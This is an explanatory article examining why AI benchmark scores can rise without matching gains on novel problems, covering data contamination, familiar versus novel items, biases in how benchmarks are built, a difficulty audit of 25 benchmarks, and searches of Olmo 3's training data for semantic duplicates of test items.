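# Why AI benchmark scores can rise without matching gains on novel problems

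## What the claim says and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give different AI models the same tasks and compare the scores. MMLU, one of the best known, has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. HumanEval has short programming problems, each with automatic checks that a correct program must pass. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester marks the model's answer to each question (each "item"), often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and then averages the marks into one number or a few. The result also depends on the harness, the software around the model during the test, which sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts.

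People usually read a benchmark score as a sign of how the model will do on problems outside the benchmark. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) calls it a "strong assumption" that a high score reliably indicates an ability to generalize, which means succeeding on problems the model has not met. The assumption looks weakest where a benchmark consists of existing material such as exams, competition archives and public code, because the models were also trained on that material or material much like it. Scores could then rise for years while performance on rare or new problems barely improved. People who argue about whether this has happened often mean different things by "familiar", "rare" and "new".

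### How a model gets its training distribution

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Its training distribution is the mix of material in that collection, including how often each kind occurs. Developers determine this mix, partly on purpose and partly as a side effect of cleaning the data.

The process is unusually easy to follow in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of language models whose developers publish their data as well as the models. They started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language (English only) left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The developers then added other sources and settled on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Web pages make up 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9% and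 web pages about mathematics 2.6%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

These shares differ from the web's. To choose them, the developers trained many very small models on different mixes, tested each one on a suite of evaluation tasks, and picked the mix they predicted would do best. The pool held 34.1 billion tokens of mathematics pages and the final mix holds 152 billion, so the model went over that material more than four times. A later training stage added another 100 billion tokens, including many mathematics and programming tasks. Benchmarks can therefore shape what a model learns even if no benchmark question enters the data. The developers knew this risk and kept four benchmarks out of their decisions to check for it.

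### The well-covered region and the tail

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that tests whether a word reads the same backwards. Tutorials, homework sites and code repositories contain many versions of that function. The problem lies in the well-covered region of the training distribution, meaning the kinds of problem for which the training data has many close examples. A model can answer by interpolation, which means combining those examples.

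Now suppose the request is for the same function in a programming language with a few hundred users. The task is no deeper, but the model has learned far less that it can combine. This request belongs to the tail, meaning the many kinds of problem that each occur rarely in the training data. Olmo 3's results give a rough idea of how much a change of language can lower a score. The 32-billion-parameter base model scores 65.8 on HumanEval, which uses Python, and 36.0 on a version that poses the same problems in other languages. The comparison is crude, since several of those languages are common and some are harder to write correctly than Python. The gap also varies a lot by model. Seed 36B, which the Olmo team tested alongside its own model, scores 71.3 on HumanEval and 69.2 on the translated version, so the problems alone don't explain Olmo 3's drop.

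Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, described the tail mathematically. He treats data as a mixture of subpopulations, each with its own frequency. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and setting, and some combinations are common while others are very rare. Any finite sample from such a mixture will contain some subpopulations exactly once and miss others. Together, the rare subpopulations can make up a substantial share of the sample. If there are 50,000 kinds of item, and the frequency of the i-th most common is proportional to 1/i, then about 17% of 50,000 random draws will be the only one of their kind in the sample.

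Feldman's argument also depends on the assumption that a learner often cannot predict well on a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it. This is reasonable for a classifier that has to learn many unrelated labels. But a large language model might carry a method over from one kind of problem to another, so for such a model the assumption is close to the point in dispute.

### Leaked items and familiar items

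A test item has leaked if the item itself, usually with its answer, is in the training data. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which the developer's web crawler picks up a file containing the entire test set. Some leaks are partial, for example when a test draws on several sources and only some of them reach the training data. Paraphrased and translated copies also count as leaks, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies them as direct contamination. A semantic duplicate is a training item that is worded differently from a test item but is enough to teach the test item's solution.

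An item can be familiar to a model without having leaked. If a teacher writes a new problem about two trains, with departure times and speeds that nobody has used before, a search for overlapping text will find nothing, but the model has still been trained on thousands of problems about two trains. *Benchmark Contamination* puts such items in a separate category, "distributional" contamination, where the item is new but its template is not. It is better to keep the word "contamination" for leaked items and their equivalents, because the remedies differ. New questions solve the problem of leaks, but they don't reduce familiarity if they follow the old template.

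In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them because the search results contained both a good part of the question's wording and the correct answer. As an estimate of leaked questions, that figure could be too high, since a page can be online without being in a given model's training data, or too low, since a handful of search results will miss many copies. Even an exact count of leaks wouldn't show how many of the other questions have close matches in the training data.

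### Hard problems and novel problems

A problem is novel if no training example, even reworded or adapted, would be enough to solve it. Novelty is different from difficulty. A competition problem may defeat nearly everyone who tries it and still be solvable with a technique that appears in dozens of published solutions. A newly invented board game may have a winning move that has no precedent but that a ten-year-old can find in a minute. Novelty is also different from rarity, because a rare problem has few precedents, but one good precedent may be enough to solve it.

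People tend to judge a question's difficulty by how well other people do on it, but the same questions may not be hard for models. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, points to GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on its hardest questions, but only twice as well on the easier ones. The language models that GPQA's makers tested scored about the same on both. Fodor takes this as a hint that the models rely on superficial heuristics. The result much more readily supports a more modest claim, that a question's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

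Whether a test is novel also depends on what the model was trained on, so a test can stop being novel as training data changes. The best-documented case comes from image recognition. Researchers used to train models on ImageNet, a collection made up mostly of photographs, and then test them on sketches and paintings of the same objects. They were deliberately creating a distribution shift, which is a difference between the kinds of item in training and the kinds in the test. CLIP, a later model trained on images and captions from across the web, did far better on the sketches and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, examined the training data of such models. By their strictest count, sketches, paintings and similar images made up 0.4% of ImageNet's training images but 7.9% (about 16 million) of the images in a large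 web collection. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, its performance on drawings dropped noticeably. The same test was therefore no longer novel for models trained on web-scale data.

The same line of research shows why leaks and familiarity need separate checks. The earlier *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and the model's accuracy did not drop significantly. The millions of other drawings that stayed in the data mattered much more to its accuracy than the near-copies did.

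What counts as novel text changes constantly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the name "New Tail" for events that postdate a model's training data, but the next model's training data may cover those events thoroughly. A puzzle that is novel when it first appears can be familiar a year later, once readers have posted solutions and variants.

### Three claims that people run together

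The doubt about benchmarks contains three claims, and evidence for one often gets credited to another.

1. **The familiarity claim:** benchmarks made from existing material consist mostly of familiar problems.
2. **The masking claim:** a high or saturated score can hide failure on rare problems. (A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer tell them apart, a condition that *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studies across many tests.)
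3. **The no-transfer claim:** gains on such benchmarks do not track gains on novel problems.

The familiarity claim is only about what tests contain. Badhe and colleagues argue for a version of it in their survey of rare knowledge. They say MMLU and similar suites take their questions largely from human exams and Wikipedia-derived trivia, so local history or niche technical specifications hardly appear. Their survey is more about facts than problem-solving, so applying their argument to problem-solving needs some care. The claim leaves open whether a model would do well or badly on material missing from a test.

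The masking claim is a matter of arithmetic. A benchmark score is a weighted average:

S = Σ wᵢ × aᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of items of kind i (the shares add up to 1) and aᵢ is the model's accuracy on that kind. For example, a benchmark might have 950 items of common kinds and 50 of rare kinds, giving weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Over four successive models, accuracy on the common items rises from 70% to 98%, while accuracy on the rare ones stays at 10%. The first model scores 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 10 = 67.0%, and the fourth scores 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 10 = 93.6%. The last two columns of the table show a case where accuracy on the rare items rises steeply instead.

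| Model | Common items | Rare items (flat) | Total | Rare items (rising) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 67.0% | 10% | 67.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 76.5% | 30% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 86.0% | 50% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 98% | 10% | 93.6% | 70% | 96.6% |

The totals rise in both cases and end three points apart. They don't show that the models learned nothing about rare problems in one case and went from failing most of them to solving most of them in the other.

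A high average limits how badly a model can have done on the rare items. A model that failed all 50 of them could not score above 95%, and one that scored 98% must have got at least 60% of them right. But this limit applies only to kinds of problem that are in the test. A kind with no items has zero weight in the average, so even a perfect score provides no direct information about it.

Burnell and colleagues give a real example of masking, in which a system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. They point out that testing only on light-skinned faces would have raised the score without any change in the system. In the formula, this would have changed the weights but not the accuracies. They add that randomly dividing one pool of data into training and test items does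 not ensure that the test covers the range of the problem. Both sets follow the same distribution, so what is rare in training will also be rare in the test.

The no-transfer claim is the strongest of the three, and it does not follow from the other two. The flat 10% in the table was an assumption that the formula does not require, and practice on familiar problems might well teach a model methods that work on unfamiliar ones. Transfer can also be partial. In shallow generalization, for example, a model improves on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that pattern in some, but not all, of its training experiments.

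Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, stated a well-known version of the no-transfer claim in November 2025, in an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to students of competitive programming, one of whom practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and memorizes every technique, while another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, but to a greater degree. He suspects that developers design training tasks with the tests in mind because they want good results on release. He offered this as a possible explanation, based partly on hearsay, and his student analogy doesn't measure how well models generalize.

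Fodor makes a more academic argument for a similar conclusion. He argues that developers fit their models to benchmarks and that few benchmarks have been shown to be relevant to real tasks, and concludes that scores are "highly unsuitable" as a measure of general competence. If these arguments hold, they show that a rising score is weak evidence of progress on new problems, but not that the progress is missing. As evidence that it is missing, Fodor cites separate studies in which models did poorly on altered or misleading versions of tasks. Most of those studies used models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which newer models have since surpassed.

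The no-transfer claim is that the gap between models' benchmark scores and their accuracy on novel problems persists or widens as the scores rise. Testing it properly requires measuring both for each of a series of models, using problems that were novel to each model when it took the test, because a single bad result on novel problems shows a gap on only one date.

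## Why tests made from existing material favour familiar problems

For decades, machine-learning researchers made most of their tests by splitting a single collection of data. They might gather 60,000 labelled photographs, shuffle them, train a model on 50,000 and keep the other 10,000 for the test. Because the split is random, whatever is rare in the training data is also rare in the test, so the score depends mostly on how well the model handles the kinds of examples that were common in training.

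### What a random split guarantees

The method became standard for a good reason. Suppose a test has n items drawn independently from some distribution, and nobody used those items to train or choose the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, a basic tool of learning theory, the probability that the score differs from the model's true accuracy on that distribution by more than t is at most

2 × exp(−2nt²)

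For a test of 1,000 items, this puts the score within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time. The guarantee holds for any model, including one that only memorizes its training examples and copies the answer from the closest one.

"True accuracy" here means average accuracy on new draws from the same distribution. The guarantee doesn't cover any other distribution. Suppose 70% of the tasks in a job follow the test's mix, and the other 30% are of kinds the test never includes. A model with a true accuracy of 95% on the test's mix could score anywhere from 66.5% on the job, if it fails all the tasks of the missing kinds, to 96.5%, if it gets them all right. Adding thousands more items of the kinds already in the test wouldn't narrow that range.

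The guarantee is also weak for rare kinds of item, even within the test's own distribution. If 50 of the 1,000 items are of rare kinds, the same formula allows the model's measured accuracy on them to be off by about 19 points in either direction. Each of the 50 might also be the only item of its kind, and a kind that makes up one draw in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the test at all. A random split therefore includes too few items of each rare kind to measure the model's accuracy on it, regardless of how models learn.

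Language models complicate the argument because nobody splits the web into training and test sets. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* explains that models now train on web crawls, so evaluators neither know nor control what was in a model's training data. A benchmark's mix of material can therefore differ from the training mix, and sometimes it gives rare material a larger share. MMLU, for example, has at least 100 test questions for each of its 57 subjects, so abstract algebra probably makes up a larger share of the test than of the web.

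So the sampling argument extends to language models only if benchmark makers tend to pick the kinds of item that are common in web data. How they find and check their items gives several reasons to expect this.

### Where the items come from

A benchmark needs hundreds or thousands of items, and the easiest way to get them is to collect questions people have already written. For MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources. They took practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States medical licensing exam, questions from undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books.

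Exam preparation material follows a syllabus, and a topic usually gets into a syllabus after many people have taught it and written about it. A practice question is useful only if it resembles the questions that the student will meet later, so its writer has a reason to make it typical. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, assumes that models have already picked up the necessary knowledge by reading large amounts of internet text. This design suits a test of knowledge, but it makes the score poor evidence about problems that no such text covers.

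SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built it in 2023 from 12 popular open-source Python projects. More than half of its 2,294 tasks come from just two of them. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplied 850, and SymPy, a library for algebra, supplied 386. Popular projects were a reasonable choice because they tend to be well maintained and well tested, but they also have the most tutorials, forum answers and copied code on the web. SWE-bench has no tasks from unusual programs with few users, which have little or none of this material.

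For GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems released in 2021, OpenAI had contractors write new problems rather than copy existing ones. It asked for variety and tried to avoid problems that differed only in superficial details. But the problems are all of a very common kind, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. OpenAI also gave the contractors sample questions generated by GPT-3, an earlier language model, as inspiration. Some of the new problems may therefore have started as typical word problems produced by a language model.

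### The need for a known answer

A tester normally needs a right answer to mark against, so somebody must have solved the problem already. Exam questions come with an answer key, and SWE-bench uses fixes by each project's own programmers instead. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and looked for accepted ones that resolved a reported problem. A bug that nobody has understood well enough to fix therefore can't become a SWE-bench task.

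Some critics think this requirement leaves benchmarks with only formulaic problems. A mathematician who discovers something new and important while writing a benchmark question will publish it as a research paper instead. A programmer who thinks of a much better algorithm will also have better uses for it than a test. That leaves the benchmark with problems that people basically know how to solve. Such a problem may still be hard for a graduate student, who can't have read everything, but a model may only need to adapt a nearly identical solution from an obscure article or an old forum thread.

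The argument is convincing for major discoveries, but it is too broad in counting every problem with a known answer as familiar. Someone who invents a new puzzle knows its answer, but the puzzle can still be novel to every existing model. One remedy that follows from the argument is to build tests from papers that appeared after a model's training data ends. That would help, although many new papers are fairly routine.

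Benchmark makers can also set problems that nobody has solved, as long as they have some way to check an answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has done this with a collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Its *RIP classic benchmarks* explains that people have tried and failed to solve these mathematical problems, but a program can evaluate a proposed solution. Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. For example, even if nobody knows the factors of a very large number, a computer can instantly multiply two candidates to check them.

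### What automatic grading leaves out

Most benchmark makers want a program to check answers so they can test dozens of models on thousands of items at little cost. This restricts the form an answer can take. MMLU accepts one of four letters, and GSM8K compares the model's final number with the one in the answer key.

SWE-bench runs the project's own tests on the model's repair, so it needed pull requests that included test code, with at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. Of roughly 90,000 pull requests, about 11,400 had been accepted, resolved a reported problem and changed test files. Only 2,294 of those, about 2.5% of the original pool, also installed properly and had tests that behaved as required. Most of the rejected changes were probably ordinary work that lacked tests or a link to a problem report, so the low survival rate doesn't measure how much novelty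 the process removed. But the process does favour work that is easy to test. It's much easier to write a test for a function that returns the wrong date than for a redesign that will make a program simpler to extend next year.

In mathematics, automatic grading favours problems that end in a number over problems that ask for a proof. Evan Chen, a mathematics olympiad coach, compares the International Mathematical Olympiad with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. FrontierMath problems are meant for a solver who has a Python console and a large amount of reference text, and Chen thinks this is why the benchmark can use problems that need only a short, checkable answer. Olympiad contestants can't look things up, and many Olympiad problems have no short answer to check.

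Programs can mark even less of the work in other fields. Epoch AI suggests asking whether an AI system could win a best-paper award at a conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. Such tests would be messier and need human judges, but they would reward originality directly, which multiple-choice questions can't do.

### What annotator agreement removes

Benchmark makers often check their items by asking other people to answer them. For GSM8K, OpenAI had contractors solve problems that other contractors had written, and it fixed or discarded any problem where the answers differed. When it checked a smaller sample again, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. In 2024 OpenAI used a similar process to make SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner 500-task subset of SWE-bench. Three software developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI removed a task if any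 of them reported a serious flaw, such as a vague description or an unfair test.

These checks improve the benchmarks by catching many faulty items, but two people can also disagree about a good question if it is unusual enough that one of them gets it wrong. Suppose a benchmark maker starts with 900 ordinary problems and 100 unusual ones, and a second solver is right on 98% of the ordinary problems and 70% of the unusual ones. If the maker discards every disagreement, 882 ordinary problems and 70 unusual ones remain, and the share of unusual problems drops from 10% to 7.4%. Repairing disputed problems instead of discarding them, as OpenAI sometimes did, would reduce this loss.

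Many quick tasks passed the checks on SWE-bench Verified. By Oliver Chen's count in *State of Benchmarks*, a person can solve 194 of the 500 tasks (39%) in under 15 minutes. A quick fix can still be unprecedented, but a set with so many short tasks probably contains a lot of routine repairs.

Several mildly biased checks can together produce a strong bias. If a pool has 8,000 familiar items and 2,000 unusual ones, and each of four checks keeps 80% of the familiar items and 50% of the unusual ones, about 3,277 familiar items and 125 unusual ones survive. The unusual share falls from 20% to less than 4%. These rates are made up, and the real effect is likely to be smaller than such a calculation gives because the checks overlap. For example, a question with no clear answer would fail both the grading check and the agreement check, but it can only be removed once.

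Some benchmarks instead select for questions that models find difficult. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, asked contributors for ones that leading models got wrong. This raises the share of questions that are difficult for models and possibly the share that are unfamiliar. It also raises the share with a wrong answer in the key, because a model that answers such a question correctly will appear to have failed it.

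A more systematic approach is to decide what a test should represent and then sample from that. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that benchmark makers invest in principled task sampling, make the test's composition easy to inspect, and compare scores with real-world measures. One of its examples is GDPval, an attempt at a representative sample of knowledge work. Representative sampling would correct a bias towards tasks that are easy to collect, but rare tasks would still be rare in the sample. Measuring performance on rare tasks requires including extra ones, just as pollsters interview extra members of small groups.

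### An audit of difficulty

Test makers who want to choose a test's weights deliberately need a scale for arranging its items. Difficulty is one of the easier ones to measure. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* to audit 25 popular benchmarks in seven domains: mathematics, coding, agentic tasks (in which a model takes a series of actions), logic, science, instruction-following and medicine.

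For most of the benchmarks, they ran 12 models of very different strength on every item, with up to 32 attempts each. For the agentic ones they relied on existing results from between 15 and 66 models. They then estimated difficulties with item response theory, a method from the study of human exams. Each model j gets an ability θⱼ and each item i gets a difficulty bᵢ, and the basic version of the method sets the probability of a correct answer at

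P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model one unit stronger has a 73% chance. After estimating abilities and difficulties, the team rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark to run from 0 to 1.

They measure mismatch as the Wasserstein distance between the benchmark's difficulties and a target distribution. If each item is an equal heap of sand placed on a ruler at its difficulty, this is the smallest average distance the sand must move to form the target's pattern. They measure coverage by the largest gap between two neighbouring difficulties.

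Suppose a benchmark has five items with difficulties 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and the target is an even spread at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle three items have to move by 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, so the average move across all five is 0.18. The largest gap between neighbouring items is 0.7, from 0.3 to 1.

Sun and colleagues used an even spread of difficulties as the target throughout. They prove that this is the safest choice when we don't know at which difficulties two models differ, because it is the only target that preserves the average difference between the models in the worst case. They don't claim that it suits every purpose, and a company with mostly easy tasks should choose a target with mostly easy items.

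Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
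| AMC23 (mathematics contest) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME24 (mathematics contest) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| SWE-bench-Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 |

The mismatch limits how far a benchmark can distort the comparison between two models. If the gap between their scores changes with difficulty at a rate of at most L points across the full difficulty scale, the benchmark can misstate the average gap by at most L times the mismatch. For example, suppose two models do equally well on the easiest items of MATH-500, and the stronger one's lead grows steadily to 40 points on the hardest. Then L is 40, and the benchmark can misstate the average lead by at most 40 × 0.164, or about 6.6 points. The average lead on an even spread of difficulty would be 20 points, so the stronger model would still rank first. Two models that were only three or four points apart on average, with a lead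 that varied as steeply, might change places.

If a model improves only within a range no wider than the largest gap in difficulty between a benchmark's items, the improvement may fall entirely inside that gap, and repeating the test won't reveal it. The benchmark can therefore underrate progress, whereas the usual worry is that scores are inflated.

Some of the large gaps are what one would expect from small tests. If 30 items were scattered at random along the scale, the largest gap would average about 0.13. The largest gaps in the three AIME contests in the audit are 0.179 (2024), 0.158 (2025) and 0.119 (2026). Sun and colleagues acknowledge that size matters, but point out that the gaps exist whatever their cause. HumanEval's largest gap is more striking, because it is nearly five times the average of about 0.035 expected for 164 items scattered at random.

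Difficulty is only a partial measure of novelty, even when it is estimated from models instead of people. An item can be hard for models because they have seen nothing like it, but also because it needs a long calculation, its wording is vague or its answer key is wrong. The fitted difficulty doesn't distinguish between these causes. It partly reflects unfamiliarity, since models tend to fail kinds of items they have rarely seen. But a test made up entirely of familiar problems would still have easiest and hardest items, and rescaling would still spread their difficulties from 0 to 1. The mismatch also has no sign, so a high value could mean too many easy items or too many hard ones.

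SWE-bench-Mini has one of the lowest mismatches in the audit, although SWE-bench takes all its tasks from a dozen well-known projects. SWE-bench-Mini's items are spread fairly evenly across difficulty levels, but this doesn't affect how many close precedents they have.

The team's method for repairing benchmarks also favours familiar problems. A language model rewrites existing items near a gap in difficulty until one fills it, and human experts review the new items before they go in. Adding three such items to each of eight benchmarks cut the combined size of the three largest gaps by between 21% and 39%. The added levels of difficulty give the test finer resolution. But each new item is a variant of an old one, in the same format and style, so the repaired benchmark doesn't necessarily cover any new kind of problem.

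### What "interpolation" can mean

Ranking test items by familiarity would require measuring how far each one is from the training data. The geometric definition of interpolation offers one such test. Each example is represented as a point, with coordinates such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the original points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. By this definition, a model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates when the point falls outside.

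Many people assumed that models do well on test data because the test points lie inside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this almost never happens. They start from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Draw N points at random from the inside of a ball in d dimensions, with every location equally likely, and then draw one more. As d grows, the probability that the last point lies in the hull of the others approaches 1 if N is greater than

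2^(d/2) / d

and approaches 0 if N is smaller. With 100 dimensions the threshold is 2⁵⁰ / 100, or about 11 trillion points. That is over a thousand times the number of web documents in Olmo 3's pool after the removal of duplicates. And 100 dimensions is very few, since the photographs in the ImageNet data that Balestriero and colleagues used have 150,528. With 200 dimensions the threshold is already about 6 × 10²⁷.

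A point lies outside the hull if it sticks out further than every other point in even one direction. A space with many dimensions has so many directions that a new point nearly always sticks out in at least one.

The theorem applies to points spread evenly in a ball, in the limit of large d, so the figure for 100 dimensions is only an estimate. Real photographs are far from evenly spread, and their structure could keep new ones inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues checked this with three image collections, using both raw pixels and the internal representation of a neural network, which turns each photograph into 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, picked at random, about 90% of ImageNet's test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 numbers it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. The formula gives a threshold of only about 1,100 points for 30 dimensions,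 and the training set had around a million, so the formula if anything underestimates how much data real photographs would need.

"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" concludes that working models are practically always extrapolating in the geometric sense, meaning that new inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training data. Since many of these models are also very accurate, the paper argues that an input's position inside or outside the hull tells us little about whether a model will generalize.

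This result only rules out the hull as a measure of familiarity. Even if every test item is an extrapolation in this sense, a good score doesn't necessarily show an ability to go beyond the training data. Suppose one training photograph has a brighter corner pixel than all the others. A copy of it with that pixel slightly brighter lies outside the hull, although nobody would call it new. The average of a training photograph of a cat and one of a truck, which would look like a double exposure, lies inside the hull by definition, but there may be nothing like it in the training data.

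One of Balestriero and colleagues' own experiments also shows the difference between being close to existing samples and lying inside their hull. They placed data along a curve that bends through many dimensions, so a single number gives a point's position on the curve. With many samples, a new point on the curve will have close neighbours on either side but will still usually lie outside the hull, because the data needed to fill the hull grows exponentially with the number of dimensions through which the curve bends.

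The convex-hull result doesn't rule out interpolation in the looser sense of combining close training examples. A new item can be close to old ones without being a weighted average of them. For example, the new problem about two trains is still close to thousands of others.

The looser idea is also difficult to apply, because it requires a definition of "close". The simplest method is to compare words, but this can make problems seem either more or less alike than they are. Two questions may differ only by the word "not" and have opposite answers. A problem about two pipes filling a tank may share hardly any words with one about two people painting a fence, though the same equation solves both. A model that treats the pipe and fence problems as the same has more close examples to draw on than a model that doesn't. So how familiar a problem is depends partly on how well the model recognises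 what problems have in common, which is a large part of what people mean by generalizing. Someone who thinks models merely interpolate and someone who thinks they reason abstractly could therefore describe the same success in different words.

Sorting whole tasks into familiar and new ones is also open to objection, because a real task can be familiar to a model in some respects and new in others. With a bug in a Django website, for example, the programming language, toolkit and error message may all be very familiar, while the way two of the site's modules interact may have no precedent. Even a task made entirely of familiar parts can be new as a whole. There are 161,700 ways to choose three techniques out of 100, and a model that has seen every technique many times may have seen only a small fraction of those combinations. A benchmark made from existing material can therefore contain more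 new problems than a list of its topics would suggest.

The objection also makes failures harder to interpret. Language models have long been weak at spatial reasoning, and there are several plausible explanations. The models may be unable to go beyond their training data, the training text may contain too few descriptions of space, the models may have enough examples but combine them badly, or their design may be unsuited to the task. A low score on unusual spatial puzzles is compatible with all of these, so it doesn't by itself show that language models extrapolate worse than people. To narrow the possibilities, an experimenter has to control what the model saw in training, or take a problem the model can solve and change one aspect at a time.

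## Experiments that trace test scores to the training data

Between 2022 and 2024, several teams tested whether models do better on material that appears more often in their training data. In 2022 Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to models with public training data. In some tests, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on problems containing the most common tenth of numbers than on those containing the least common tenth. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that a model was more likely to answer a trivia question correctly if many training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. When they retrained a model without some of those documents, it did worse on the matching questions. In 2024 Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues extended this work to models trained on images and captions, and found that each further gain of the same size required a concept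 to become many times more common. These teams counted small units such as numbers, facts and concepts. Later researchers have searched training data for whole problems, and have changed what a model trains on to see which scores change.

### Searching the training data for duplicates

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Ari Spiesberger, Juan Vazquez and colleagues did both with Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They first searched it for duplicates of the items in four benchmarks. MBPP has 257 short Python tasks that an entry-level programmer could solve, and CodeForces has 468 problems from programming competitions. MuSR has 250 murder mysteries, each with two suspects. ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles that involve filling in a grid from a list of clues.

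The team took a 1% sample of the base model's training data, plus all the examples that the developers later used to turn it into an assistant. An embedding model converted each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors a and b agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

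The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each test item, the team collected the training texts with the highest similarity and used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to classify whether they were duplicates. The team needed this step because similarity is only a rough guide. Even among pairs above 0.8, the model classified only 60% to 85% as duplicates.

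The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the CodeForces problems (78% in an early version of the paper), but none for MuSR. It also found word-for-word copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzles, with their solutions, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers.

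The ZebraLogic copies seem to have had a fairly small effect. Olmo 3's score on the benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the stage that included them, and the team thinks the copies probably caused the rise. But the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where the team found no duplicates.

Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test items from their data with a filter that looks for long runs of text shared with a benchmark. Most developers' filters work this way. Spiesberger's team looked at the published methods for nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and every method the developers named compares wording. Such filters miss nearly all semantic duplicates, and no single decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of the ones the team had found. Keeping a test set private wouldn't prevent them either, because people often write equivalent problems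 independently.

The team used a broad definition of a duplicate, however. It sorted 1,150 of the CodeForces pairs and 1,200 of the MBPP pairs by how the training text was related to the test item:

| Relation to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| More general version of the problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same problem, reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
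| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Solution in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Opposite problem, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |

One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string. Its "duplicate" in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The two problems become the same if you count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. But a model that has learned to solve the list problem still has to recognise this, and recognising that a new problem is equivalent to an old one is often the hard part of competition programming.

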